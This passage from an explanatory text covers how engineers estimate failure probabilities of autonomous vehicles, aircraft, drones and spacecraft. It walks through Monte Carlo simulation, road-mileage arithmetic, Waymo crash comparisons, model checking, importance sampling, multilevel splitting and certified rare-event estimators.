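The simulator can also reveal failures that a generator leaves out. About 110 metres along the runway, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centre line, and the aircraft left the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft stayed on course. Random simulation took an average of 145 runs to find one such failure. At night the marking was too dark to cause the error, but the aircraft failed from other starting positions because the centre line was hard to see.

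Katz and colleagues used the same runway but a different estimating network. Their training images came from a stretch that began about 300 metres along the runway. If both groups measured from the same point, the generator's training images did not include the marking. A proof based on that generator could be correct and still not cover an aircraft that starts 200 metres further back.

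## How do repeated runs give a probability of failure?

One rollout shows what happens under one set of conditions. If engineers run many rollouts with randomly drawn conditions, the share that fail estimates the failure probability. This method, *Monte Carlo simulation*, works with any simulator because it uses only the outcome of each run. Its main drawback is that estimating the probability of a rare failure requires a huge number of runs.

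### Counting failures

For the crop-row vehicle, the procedure is:

1. Draw a starting heading and distance, a crop, a growth stage and a light level from the assumed distribution.
2. Simulate 100 steps.
3. Record 1 if the vehicle left the safe region at any step, and 0 if it did not.
4. Repeat with new random draws until there are $N$ runs.
5. Add up the recorded numbers and divide by $N$.

Let $p$ be the true failure probability. Each recorded number is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $N$ independent numbers divides the variance by $N$. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

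$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If the runs produce enough failures, the estimate falls within one standard error of $p$ about two thirds of the time and within two standard errors about 95% of the time.

An error of 0.001 is negligible if $p$ is 0.5, but it makes the estimate useless if $p$ is one in a million. For rare failures, engineers therefore look at the relative error $r$, which is the standard error divided by $p$. Solving for the number of runs gives

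$$N = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

With a relative error of 10%, the formula gives:

| Failure probability | Runs needed | Expected failures | Time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 99 | 2.75 hours |
| One in a million | about 100 million | 100 | about 3.2 years |

A thousand computers could finish the longer job in about 28 hours. Both jobs need about 100 failures, because the expected number of failures, $Np$, is roughly $1/r^2$. Engineers don't know $p$ in advance, but they can keep running the simulator until about 100 runs have failed. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

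The number of runs needed does not depend on how many factors vary. Ten factors with ten levels each have ten billion combinations, but 9,900 random runs are enough to estimate a failure probability of 1%. This is possible because Monte Carlo simulation estimates only the share of runs that fail and does not check every combination. It can therefore easily miss a rare combination that always causes a crash.

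An engineer who sees no failures may become overconfident. If $p$ is one in a million, 100,000 runs have about a 90% chance of containing no failure. The estimate is then zero, and the standard error calculated from it is also zero, which makes the estimate look certain. Engineers need a different rule for this case, or one of the sampling methods designed for rare failures.

### The assumed share of fog

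In an invented example, a simulated car fails in 1 of 10,000 runs in clear weather and 1 of 100 runs in fog. If $w$ is the share of foggy runs, the overall failure probability is

$$p = 0.01\,w + 0.0001\,(1-w)$$

| Share of foggy runs | Failures per 10,000 runs | Share of failures that happen in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 5% | 6.0 | 84% |
| 20% | 20.8 | 96% |

Every row uses the same car and simulator. With 1% fog, a million runs would give an estimated probability of failure with a relative error of about 7%, but assuming 5% fog instead triples the estimate.

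Weather records give the share of foggy hours in a region, but the share of driving done in fog also depends on when the operator runs its cars. A company that takes its cars off the road in dense fog should use a lower share than one that drives commuters to work at dawn.

Publishing the two failure rates separately is more useful, because anyone can then weight them by how often fog and clear weather occur locally, without running the simulator again. Estimating each rate with a 10% error takes 9,900 runs in fog and about a million in clear weather. The fog rate still depends on the mix of visibilities, because a car that copes with 200 metres of visibility may fail with 50.

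### How many miles would a road test take?

A road test doesn't require an assumed mix of weather and traffic, at least for the roads tested. The arithmetic is the same, with each mile as one run. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this arithmetic to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety, using the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark.

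The shortest possible test is one in which nobody dies. If the death rate per mile is $F$, the chance of getting through one mile without a death is $R = 1 - F$, and the chance of getting through $n$ miles is $R^n$. If that chance is only 5%, a test of $n$ miles without a death is good evidence that the true rate is below $F$. The confidence level $C$ and the number of miles are therefore

$$C = 1 - R^n, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

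For 95% confidence, $\ln(0.05)$ is about −3 and $\ln R$ is very close to $-F$, so $n$ is about $3/F$. With $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, the exact formula gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 95% means that cars with 1.09 or more deaths per 100 million miles would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the cars are safe. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

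The same rule applies to simulated runs. After 100,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3 in 100,000. That upper limit is still 30 times the true value in the one-in-a-million example.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for more demanding goals, and for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. All the figures use 95% confidence:

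| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Measure a rate equal to that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Show that cars with a 20% lower rate are safer than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The 8.8 billion miles correspond to 96 deaths. This is close to the 100 failures above, because an estimate that falls within 20% of the true rate 95% of the time needs a standard error of about 10%. The figures in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, the chance would be 50%.

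Small improvements take the longest to demonstrate. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, the test would take 215 billion miles.

No company could collect billions of miles before putting its cars into service. Kalra (2017) testified to a US congressional committee, in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, that there was no proven, practical way to establish the cars' safety before widespread use. She also pointed out that the cars need real driving experience to improve, and that gaining it puts other people at risk.

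### What Waymo's mileage shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Most of these miles came from carrying passengers, so they are evidence about cars already in service.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rates correspond to about 182 crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. With 182 crashes, the standard error is about 7% of Waymo's rate, so chance cannot explain the difference.

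An error in the human benchmark could affect the result more than chance does. Waymo increases the human figure because US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag inflates are a useful check because Waymo doesn't adjust the human figure for them, and they are also down by 82%.

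The choice of unit can also distort the comparison. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it compares them with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers. Using the rate of crashes instead would inflate Waymo's crash rate relative to that of human drivers by about 70%.

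The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent US research group funded by insurers, found a similar reduction in injuries over about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The second figure involves some judgement because, according to the study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, the researchers read descriptions of the incidents and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported each one.

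Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample there was small.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had the same rate, there would still be about a 20% chance of at most one death. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it does not report them separately.

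The paper groups crashes that cause serious injury or death into one category and reports a 95% reduction, or about three crashes instead of 58. With only three crashes, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. This is strong evidence that severe crashes are less common, but the death rate could have fallen by more or less than the rate of serious injuries.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But the original crashes were all between human drivers, so the study could not reveal a fatal mistake that only a self-driving car would make.

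### New software and untried weather

Many versions of Waymo's software drove its 271 million miles. Waymo pools the miles from all versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each part for a reliable comparison. The result is therefore an average over past versions, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown.

Suppose a new version doubles the injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. After 5 million miles, we would expect about seven injury crashes instead of three. Waymo could raise an alarm at seven, since an unchanged version would reach that number only about 5% of the time. But the worse version would stay below seven about half the time. Waymo therefore checks each version before release, partly in simulation, and uses the crash record afterwards to test whether those checks work.

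The record provides even less evidence about weather that is missing from it. The five areas in the comparison (Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta) get little snow, and Waymo acknowledges that neither its own figures nor the human ones cover driving in snow. Its winter testing adds little evidence, because even 50,000 snowy miles without an injury crash would only rule out injury crash rates above about 60 per million miles, or 16 times the human benchmark for city streets.

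A crash rate measured in one place also does not fully carry over to another with different traffic. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The same cars would probably show a smaller overall reduction in a city where rear-end crashes made up more of the total. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first 56.7 million miles and found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

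Simulation can cover far more miles than road driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. The simulated total exceeds the 8.8 billion miles in the table, but simulated miles can replace real ones only if the simulator produces failures at the same rate as real driving.

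### Planning a spacecraft's flyby

A spacecraft mission can turn out in many ways besides success and failure. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, studied how scientists could plan for an imagined spacecraft flyby of Neptune's moon Triton. Signals from Earth would take hours to arrive, so the spacecraft would have to choose its own observations. For instance, if it detected a plume of gas from the surface, it could interrupt its mapping to photograph the plume.

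The planning team cannot know which observations the spacecraft will make, but it can estimate how likely each set is:

1. Scientists and engineers give a probability distribution for everything uncertain, such as the number of plumes, the length of each task, its power use and the chance of a camera fault.
2. The program draws a value from each distribution and simulates the flyby, using the spacecraft's own planning software.
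3. It repeats this between a handful and hundreds of thousands of times, with many computers working in parallel.
4. It groups similar results and lists them from most to least likely.

The team can then add a goal and run the simulations again. A new plume observation, for example, may reduce the chance that the spacecraft completes two earlier observations. The team can accept the lower chance, change the priorities or drop the new goal.

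The standard error shows how many runs such a decision needs. Suppose both earlier observations succeed in 700 of 1,000 runs under the old plan and 660 of 1,000 under the new one. The standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a drop of 4 points could still be due to chance. With 10,000 runs per plan, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and the same drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

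The predictions would also help controllers after the flyby. With a conventional spacecraft, they can usually compare its data with a single prediction. For an autonomous one, Castano and colleagues propose finding the group of simulated flybys that best matches the data, then looking for events that do not fit. If the spacecraft skipped a target, a camera reset might explain it, but if no simulation matches the skip, it could be a sign of a fault.

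The prediction method builds on one for NASA's Perseverance rover, but the study used mock-up planning screens and an imaginary mission, so nobody could check the predicted probabilities against a real flyby. The probabilities also depend on the scientists' assumptions about quantities such as the number of plumes, much as the car's failure probability depends on the share of fog. The team could revise those assumptions after each flyby.

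### Combining small simulations with a model checker

Simulating a whole mission thousands of times can take too long. In *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016), Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues instead simulated individual actions and used the results in a simpler model of the mission. In their example, a drone searches an area for objects, picks them up and carries them to a collection point. It may drop an object, run low on battery, make an emergency landing or run out of time.

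The simpler model has a finite number of states. Each state records the drone's grid square, its current activity, the number of objects still to find, the battery charge, the time and where the drone should resume its search. Small, detailed simulations supply the numbers for individual actions, such as how long the drone takes to position itself above an object and how much charge it uses doing so.

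A program called PRISM then calculates the probability of success without random sampling. PRISM is a *probabilistic model checker*, which means that it works out the probability of a stated outcome from all the possible transitions in a model. If $V(s)$ is the probability of success from state $s$, and $T(s, s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, then

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s, s')\,V(s')$$

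with $V = 1$ for a completed mission and $V = 0$ for a failed one. For example, suppose the drone has three squares left to search and a 10% chance of finding an object in each. If finding one object completes the mission, $V$ is 0.1 at the last square, $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ at the one before and $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.19 = 0.271$ at the first.

For a mission with three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had about 116 million states. PRISM took about 8 minutes to build it and between 5 and 14 minutes to compute each answer. Hoffmann and colleagues report that 10,000 full simulations of the same mission would take more than two weeks, or about two minutes each. At that speed, the 100 million runs needed to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure would take about 380 years.

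The probability of success was between 0.679 and 0.761. The result is a range because the model stores time in whole units. The researchers allowed each duration to round either down or up, and PRISM found the lowest and highest probabilities this could produce. The chance that the drone would search the whole area and miss an object was between 0.181 and 0.262, and the chance of an emergency landing was between 0.055 and 0.063.

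The faster method can be less precise. If the true probability of success is about 0.72, 10,000 full simulations would estimate it to within about 0.01, whereas PRISM's range is 0.08 wide. That range also doesn't account for errors in the numbers taken from the small simulations. The faster method's greatest advantage is that engineers can change the drone's decision rules and get a new answer in minutes.

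Splitting a mission into separate actions can also hide conditions that affect all of them. In an invented example, a drone has to pick up three objects, and each attempt succeeds 90% of the time in small simulations. If the attempts are independent, all three succeed with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%. But if every attempt succeeds on calm days and fails on windy ones, and 90% of days are calm, the drone completes 90% of its missions. The model would need to include wind in its state to account for this, which would increase the number of states. Hoffmann and colleagues had not yet proved that results from the simpler model hold in the full simulation.

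## How are rare failures found and their probability estimated?

Plain Monte Carlo simulation needs about 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million failure probability, because nearly all runs end without a failure. Other methods steer the simulation towards failures and can need thousands of times fewer runs, but their estimates can be far too low if they miss one of the ways the system fails.

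### Three different tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any run that breaks the requirement (*falsification*), finding the failing run with the highest probability (*most-likely failure analysis*), and estimating how often the system fails overall (*failure probability estimation*). In each case, engineers vary the *disturbances*, the random inputs to a run, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or another driver's braking.

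A method that does one of these tasks well can give misleading results on another. Suppose a simulated drone has one failing run in which a violent gust flips it over, with a probability of one in 10 million. It also has 5,000 failing runs in which a steady wind slowly pushes it into a wall, each with a probability of one in 100 million. The most likely failing run involves a violent gust, but steady wind causes 500 times as many crashes.

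Falsification gives even less information about how often a system fails, because a failing run it finds may be too improbable to happen in practice, or may occur only in the simulator. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* that three common falsification tools (S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI) do not estimate the probability of failure.

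### Measuring how close a run came to failure

If engineers record only whether each run passed or failed, a search has nothing to guide it until it finds its first failure. They therefore give each run a *robustness score*, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. The size of the score shows how far the run was from just meeting the requirement.

Scher and colleagues set out how to build the score from the wording of the requirement. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "at some point" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For the earlier rule about two aircraft (never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once), with horizontal distance $d_h$ and vertical distance $d_v$, the score is

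$$\rho = \min_t \; \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

If the aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically, the value at that moment is 300. If they are later 450 and 130 feet apart, it is 30. If 30 is the lowest value in the run, the run was safe by only 30 feet of height.

The search then tries to lower the score. One method, *simulated annealing*, works as follows:

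1. Simulate a run with random disturbances and compute its score.
2. Change the disturbances slightly and simulate again.
3. If the score falls, keep the change. If it rises by $\Delta$, keep the change anyway with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ controls how often this happens.
4. Repeat until the score is negative or the computing budget runs out.

Step 3 sometimes accepts a safer run because the search may have to pass through safer runs to reach a failure. For example, an aircraft may have to move away from another before it can turn back into that aircraft's path.

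The score's units can distort the search. The crop-row vehicle has at most 0.228 metres of room on either side and up to 30 degrees of room in its heading. If the score is the smaller of these two margins, it will nearly always be the distance, and the heading will not affect the search until the heading is almost at its limit. Dividing each margin by its maximum value solves the problem here, but Corso and colleagues note that engineers may not know the range of every variable in advance.

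Long runs are also harder to search, because the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. If a search finds no failures, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed its failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. It often uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Here the program controls the disturbances and chooses the next one from the current state. In Corso and colleagues' formulation, the reward at each step is

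$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system has failed} \\ -\lambda & \text{if the run has ended without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. The penalty $\lambda$ has to be large, or the program would earn more from a likely safe run than from an unlikely crash.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward reflects the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose a drone crashes after nine ordinary gusts (probability 0.5 each) and one violent gust (0.001), for a total reward of −13.1. It also crashes after ten fairly strong gusts (0.2 each), for a total of −16.1. The program selects the sequence with the violent gust, which is about 19 times as likely.

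Without the likelihood term, the search may settle on far-fetched failures. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated self-driving car. The network received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. In one of the crashes, three vehicles boxed the car in from different sides. An engineer can use this crash to learn how the car handles such a situation, but not how often human drivers would cause it.

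Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on this task because 99.3% of the training steps carried no risk of a crash. The researchers then discarded those steps and trained the network on the rest. This method, which they call *dense* reinforcement learning, raised the crash rate as intended.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a probability, engineers can make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability of a disturbance sequence $x$, and let $q(x)$ be its probability in the altered simulation, called the *proposal distribution*. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ does not change the failure probability:

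$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\} = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}$$

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from $q$, so engineers estimate it by drawing $N$ runs from $q$, adding up the *likelihood ratios* $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ of those that fail, and dividing by $N$. A failure that the altered simulation makes 500 times as common gets a weight of 1/500. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ is above zero for every sequence that can cause a failure.

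In an invented example, another vehicle cuts in sharply in front of a car in 1 of 1,000 runs. The car crashes in 10% of these runs and never otherwise, so its failure probability is 0.0001. Plain Monte Carlo simulation needs about a million runs to estimate this with a relative error of 10%. Suppose that engineers instead simulate a cut-in in half of 2,000 runs:

- About 1,000 runs contain a cut-in, and about 100 of them end in a crash.
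- Each crash has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$.
- The estimate is $100 \times 0.002 / 2{,}000 = 0.0001$.

The relative error is again about 10%, with 500 times fewer runs. The ideal proposal would draw only failing runs, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every run would then have a weight of $P_{\text{fail}}$, so the error would be zero. Nobody can build this proposal directly because it requires knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, but practical methods try to approximate it.

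Long runs make this difficult because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. After 100 steps, the weight is about 0.00003 if each ratio is 0.9 and about 14,000 if each is 1.1, so a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the estimate.

### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* builds a proposal in stages. Suppose a drone crashes if a sideways gust is at least 4 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 32,000 runs. The engineer starts with the real bell curve of gust strengths, centred on 0, and draws 1,000 gusts. Almost certainly none of them causes a crash, but the strongest 10% come closest. The engineer moves the centre of the curve to the average of these gusts, about 1.8 standard deviations, and draws again.

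In later rounds, the engineer weights the strongest gusts by their likelihood ratios before averaging them, which shifts the curve towards the more probable of these gusts. Its centre moves to about 3.3 and then 4.2, where more than half of the runs end in a crash. The engineer can then use this curve as the proposal for importance sampling.

How well the method works depends on the kind of curve the engineer chooses. A single bell curve works well when only gusts from one side can make the drone crash. If gusts from either side can cause a crash, a single bell curve has to either spread across both sides or cover only one.

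### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* does not need a proposal distribution. It divides a rare failure into a series of more common events, each of which brings the system closer to failing. If one run in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six levels, then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^6 = \text{one in a million}$$

For a car that might hit the vehicle ahead, the levels could be ever smaller gaps between them:

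1. Simulate a set of runs and record the smallest gap in each.
2. Keep the 10% with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among them becomes the first level.
3. Copy the remaining runs until the set is back to its original size.
4. Make random changes to the disturbances in each copy, and accept only changes that keep the run beyond the current level. A further rule favours likely disturbances, so that the runs keep their correct relative probabilities.
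5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is a collision, then multiply the shares.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applies this approach to a driving system and chooses the levels in the same way, by discarding a fixed share of the runs each time. If the runs were all independent, 5,400 runs per stage (32,400 in total) would give a relative error of about 10%. In practice, the copies resemble the runs they came from, so each copy needs several rounds of changes, and each round requires another simulation. The total number of simulations is still likely to be far below 100 million.

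*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses robustness scores as the splitting levels, so the method can cover traffic-rule violations as well as collisions.

### Choosing disturbances according to the state

A gust that would topple a leaning pendulum may not topple an upright one. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) therefore use a neural network that takes the current state and gives the average and spread of the distribution from which the next disturbance is sampled. They train the network on runs that fail or nearly fail, and estimate the failure probability from the sampled runs and their importance weights.

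They tested the method on four simulated systems: a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, and an F-16 fighter that has to pull out of a dive. Each method had 50,000 runs per estimate and produced ten estimates. The table shows their average error as a share of the true probability:

| System | Steps | Failures per million runs | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
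|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 19.6 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Crossing | 100 | 59.0 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft | 40 | 22.3 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 | 200 | 65.9 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The "true" probabilities are estimates from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced only about 200 failures, which leaves an error of about 7% in the estimate. The test therefore could not distinguish a real error of 6% in the new method from a somewhat smaller one. The new method's advantage over the other methods is much larger than this uncertainty.

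These failures are rare enough to make plain simulation inefficient, but common enough for the researchers to check the estimates. Nobody can check an estimate of one in a billion in the same way, although these methods would save the most work on failures that rare.

### Testing cars in hostile traffic

Feng and colleagues also used dense reinforcement learning to estimate crash rates. The traffic around the car behaves as in recordings of real driving, except at a few critical moments, when a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. At all other steps, the likelihood ratio is 1, which keeps the weights manageable on long trips.

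In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. About one test in 310 ended in a crash, compared with about one in 6 million in natural traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. After weighting, the results matched those from 234 million tests in natural traffic, but those tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about a third.

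The researchers then drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, when each would otherwise have needed more than 20 million. The evidence that the weighting works comes from the simulations, because nobody could drive 20 million track tests to check these estimates.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, and *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Henry Liu, the first author, also worked on the 2023 study. The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

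The tests also exposed faults that nobody had listed in advance. When another vehicle slightly encroached on the car's path as it entered a small roundabout, the car sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

People can easily confuse finding failures with measuring how often they occur. In a separate part of the assessment, the car hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs across 33 test cases in which a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose more of the difficult cases, so this figure is not the probability of hitting a real pedestrian. The estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles does correct for how often each situation arises in the simulated traffic.

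That correction can be no more accurate than the traffic model. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00, but this is weak evidence of realism because Liu and colleagues adjusted the drivers' errors to reproduce real crash statistics. The method also uses a model of a human driver to predict which manoeuvres will endanger the car, so the sampler may rarely create situations that a human would handle easily but in which the car fails.

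Neither study examines the effects of weather. The Autoware tests assumed daytime and sunny or cloudy skies, and the software received the true positions of other road users instead of sensor data. The result therefore applies to the car's decisions in fair weather and doesn't account for anything its cameras would miss in rain.

### How an estimate can be wrong and look precise

In Delecki and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the cross-entropy method underestimated the failure probability by 54% on average. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and the method sampled only one of the two. The estimates varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the estimate would not have revealed the error.

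Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this can happen even if the weights are correct. Their example is a bell curve with a failure region at each end. Suppose a drone flying down a corridor hits the right-hand wall if a gust from the left reaches 4 standard deviations, and the left-hand wall if a gust from the right reaches 3.6. The true failure probability is about 191 in a million, and five sixths of the crashes are into the left-hand wall.

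An engineer who knows only about the right-hand wall centres the proposal on a gust of 4 from the left. After 10,000 runs, the estimated failure probability will be about 32 in a million, with a reported error of about 2%, but the true probability is six times as high.

In theory, the estimate is still right on average. The proposal would produce a strong enough gust from the right about once in 70 trillion runs, and that run would have a weight of at least 5 billion. Such runs would correct the result if it were averaged over an enormous number of experiments. They do not occur in any real experiment, so the reported error reflects only the other runs.

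For the same reason, the usual warning signs don't appear. Corso and colleagues explain that large weights reveal a poor proposal, but here no run has a large weight. Plain Monte Carlo simulation is safer in this respect because it samples each kind of failure as often as it really occurs.

Mixing in ordinary runs is a partial remedy. If 10% of the runs come from the real distribution, no weight can exceed 10. However, if 1,000 ordinary runs include no crash into the left-hand wall, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that such crashes occur in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 runs. This bound is far too loose when the failure probability is a few in 100,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of runs, but the standard inequalities behind such guarantees also require a cap on the weights.

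Learning a better proposal can introduce the same error. When Feng and colleagues used their network to collect its own training data as it learned, tests in the resulting environment underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the data with a fixed rule.

Researchers disagree about how well splitting avoids the problem. Norden and colleagues argue that it finds very different kinds of failure efficiently because it assumes nothing about their shape. But in a test by Arief and colleagues with two failure regions, it underestimated the probability of failure by 30% to 40%. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains that splitting's precision depends on how thoroughly the random changes explore each level. For example, if every copy descends from runs that drifted left, small changes may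 never produce a run that drifts right.

Newer methods try to cover several failure regions at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the stages of splitting with importance sampling, and *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) addresses the cross-entropy method's instability. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a model of the system that takes little computation to run to decide where to sample.

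### Certificates against underestimation

Arief and colleagues propose that a method should have an *efficiency certificate*. If $\mu$ is the true probability and $\hat\mu$ the estimate, the method must satisfy

$$P\big(|\hat\mu - \mu| > \varepsilon\mu\big) \le \delta$$

for a chosen relative error $\varepsilon$ and a chosen risk $\delta$. The number of runs may grow only as a power of $\log(1/\mu)$. When the probability falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, plain simulation needs a million times as many runs. If a certified method's runs grow in proportion to the logarithm, it needs only twice as many.

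Importance sampling can earn this certificate if its proposal includes every *dominating point*, which is roughly the most likely failure in each separate part of the failure region. In the corridor, these are a gust of 4 from the left and a gust of 3.6 from the right. For a complex system, nobody knows all the dominating points, so Arief and colleagues settle for an upper limit on the failure probability. Their method, Deep-PrAE, works in two stages:

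1. Run the simulator with disturbances from any sampling method, and label each run as safe or failed. Train a neural network to separate the two, then adjust its threshold until it counts a run as safe only if an observed safe run had disturbances at least as extreme.
2. Find all the dominating points of the region that the network counts as failures. Place a bell curve on each, and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole region.

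The region in stage 2 contains every real failure and some safe runs, so its probability is at least as high as the true failure probability. If the network is poor, this upper limit is too high rather than dangerously low.

In the test with two failure regions, a cross-entropy method with a single bell curve underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, even though its reported error was below 5% in most cases. Deep-PrAE used samples from the same method in stage 1, but its upper and lower limits still contained the true value. A cross-entropy method with two bell curves also did well, but choosing two requires knowing how many failure regions there are.

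The guarantee depends on a condition called *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a run fails, every run with disturbances at least as extreme must fail too. This is plausible when the disturbance is how hard the car ahead brakes. It is false for a car that crashes in moderate fog but stops and waits in dense fog. After a safe run in dense fog, the method would wrongly classify moderate fog as safe. The theory also requires a known distribution of disturbances without heavy tails, such as a bell curve.

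In Arief and colleagues' driving test, 15 random inputs set the acceleration of the car in front over 60 seconds. They estimate that Deep-PrAE could use 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, to check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million, while plain simulation would take 3.7 months. The test meets the monotonicity condition only approximately, so its results support the method but are not fully covered by its guarantee.

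It is often unclear which of two scenes is more extreme for a car that steers by camera, so engineers will usually lack such a certificate. They can still run falsification from many different starting points and give each kind of failure they find its own share of the samples. The resulting estimate covers only those kinds of failure, so it is best read as a lower limit on how often the simulated system fails.

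## How can a cheap mathematical model replace most of the simulation?

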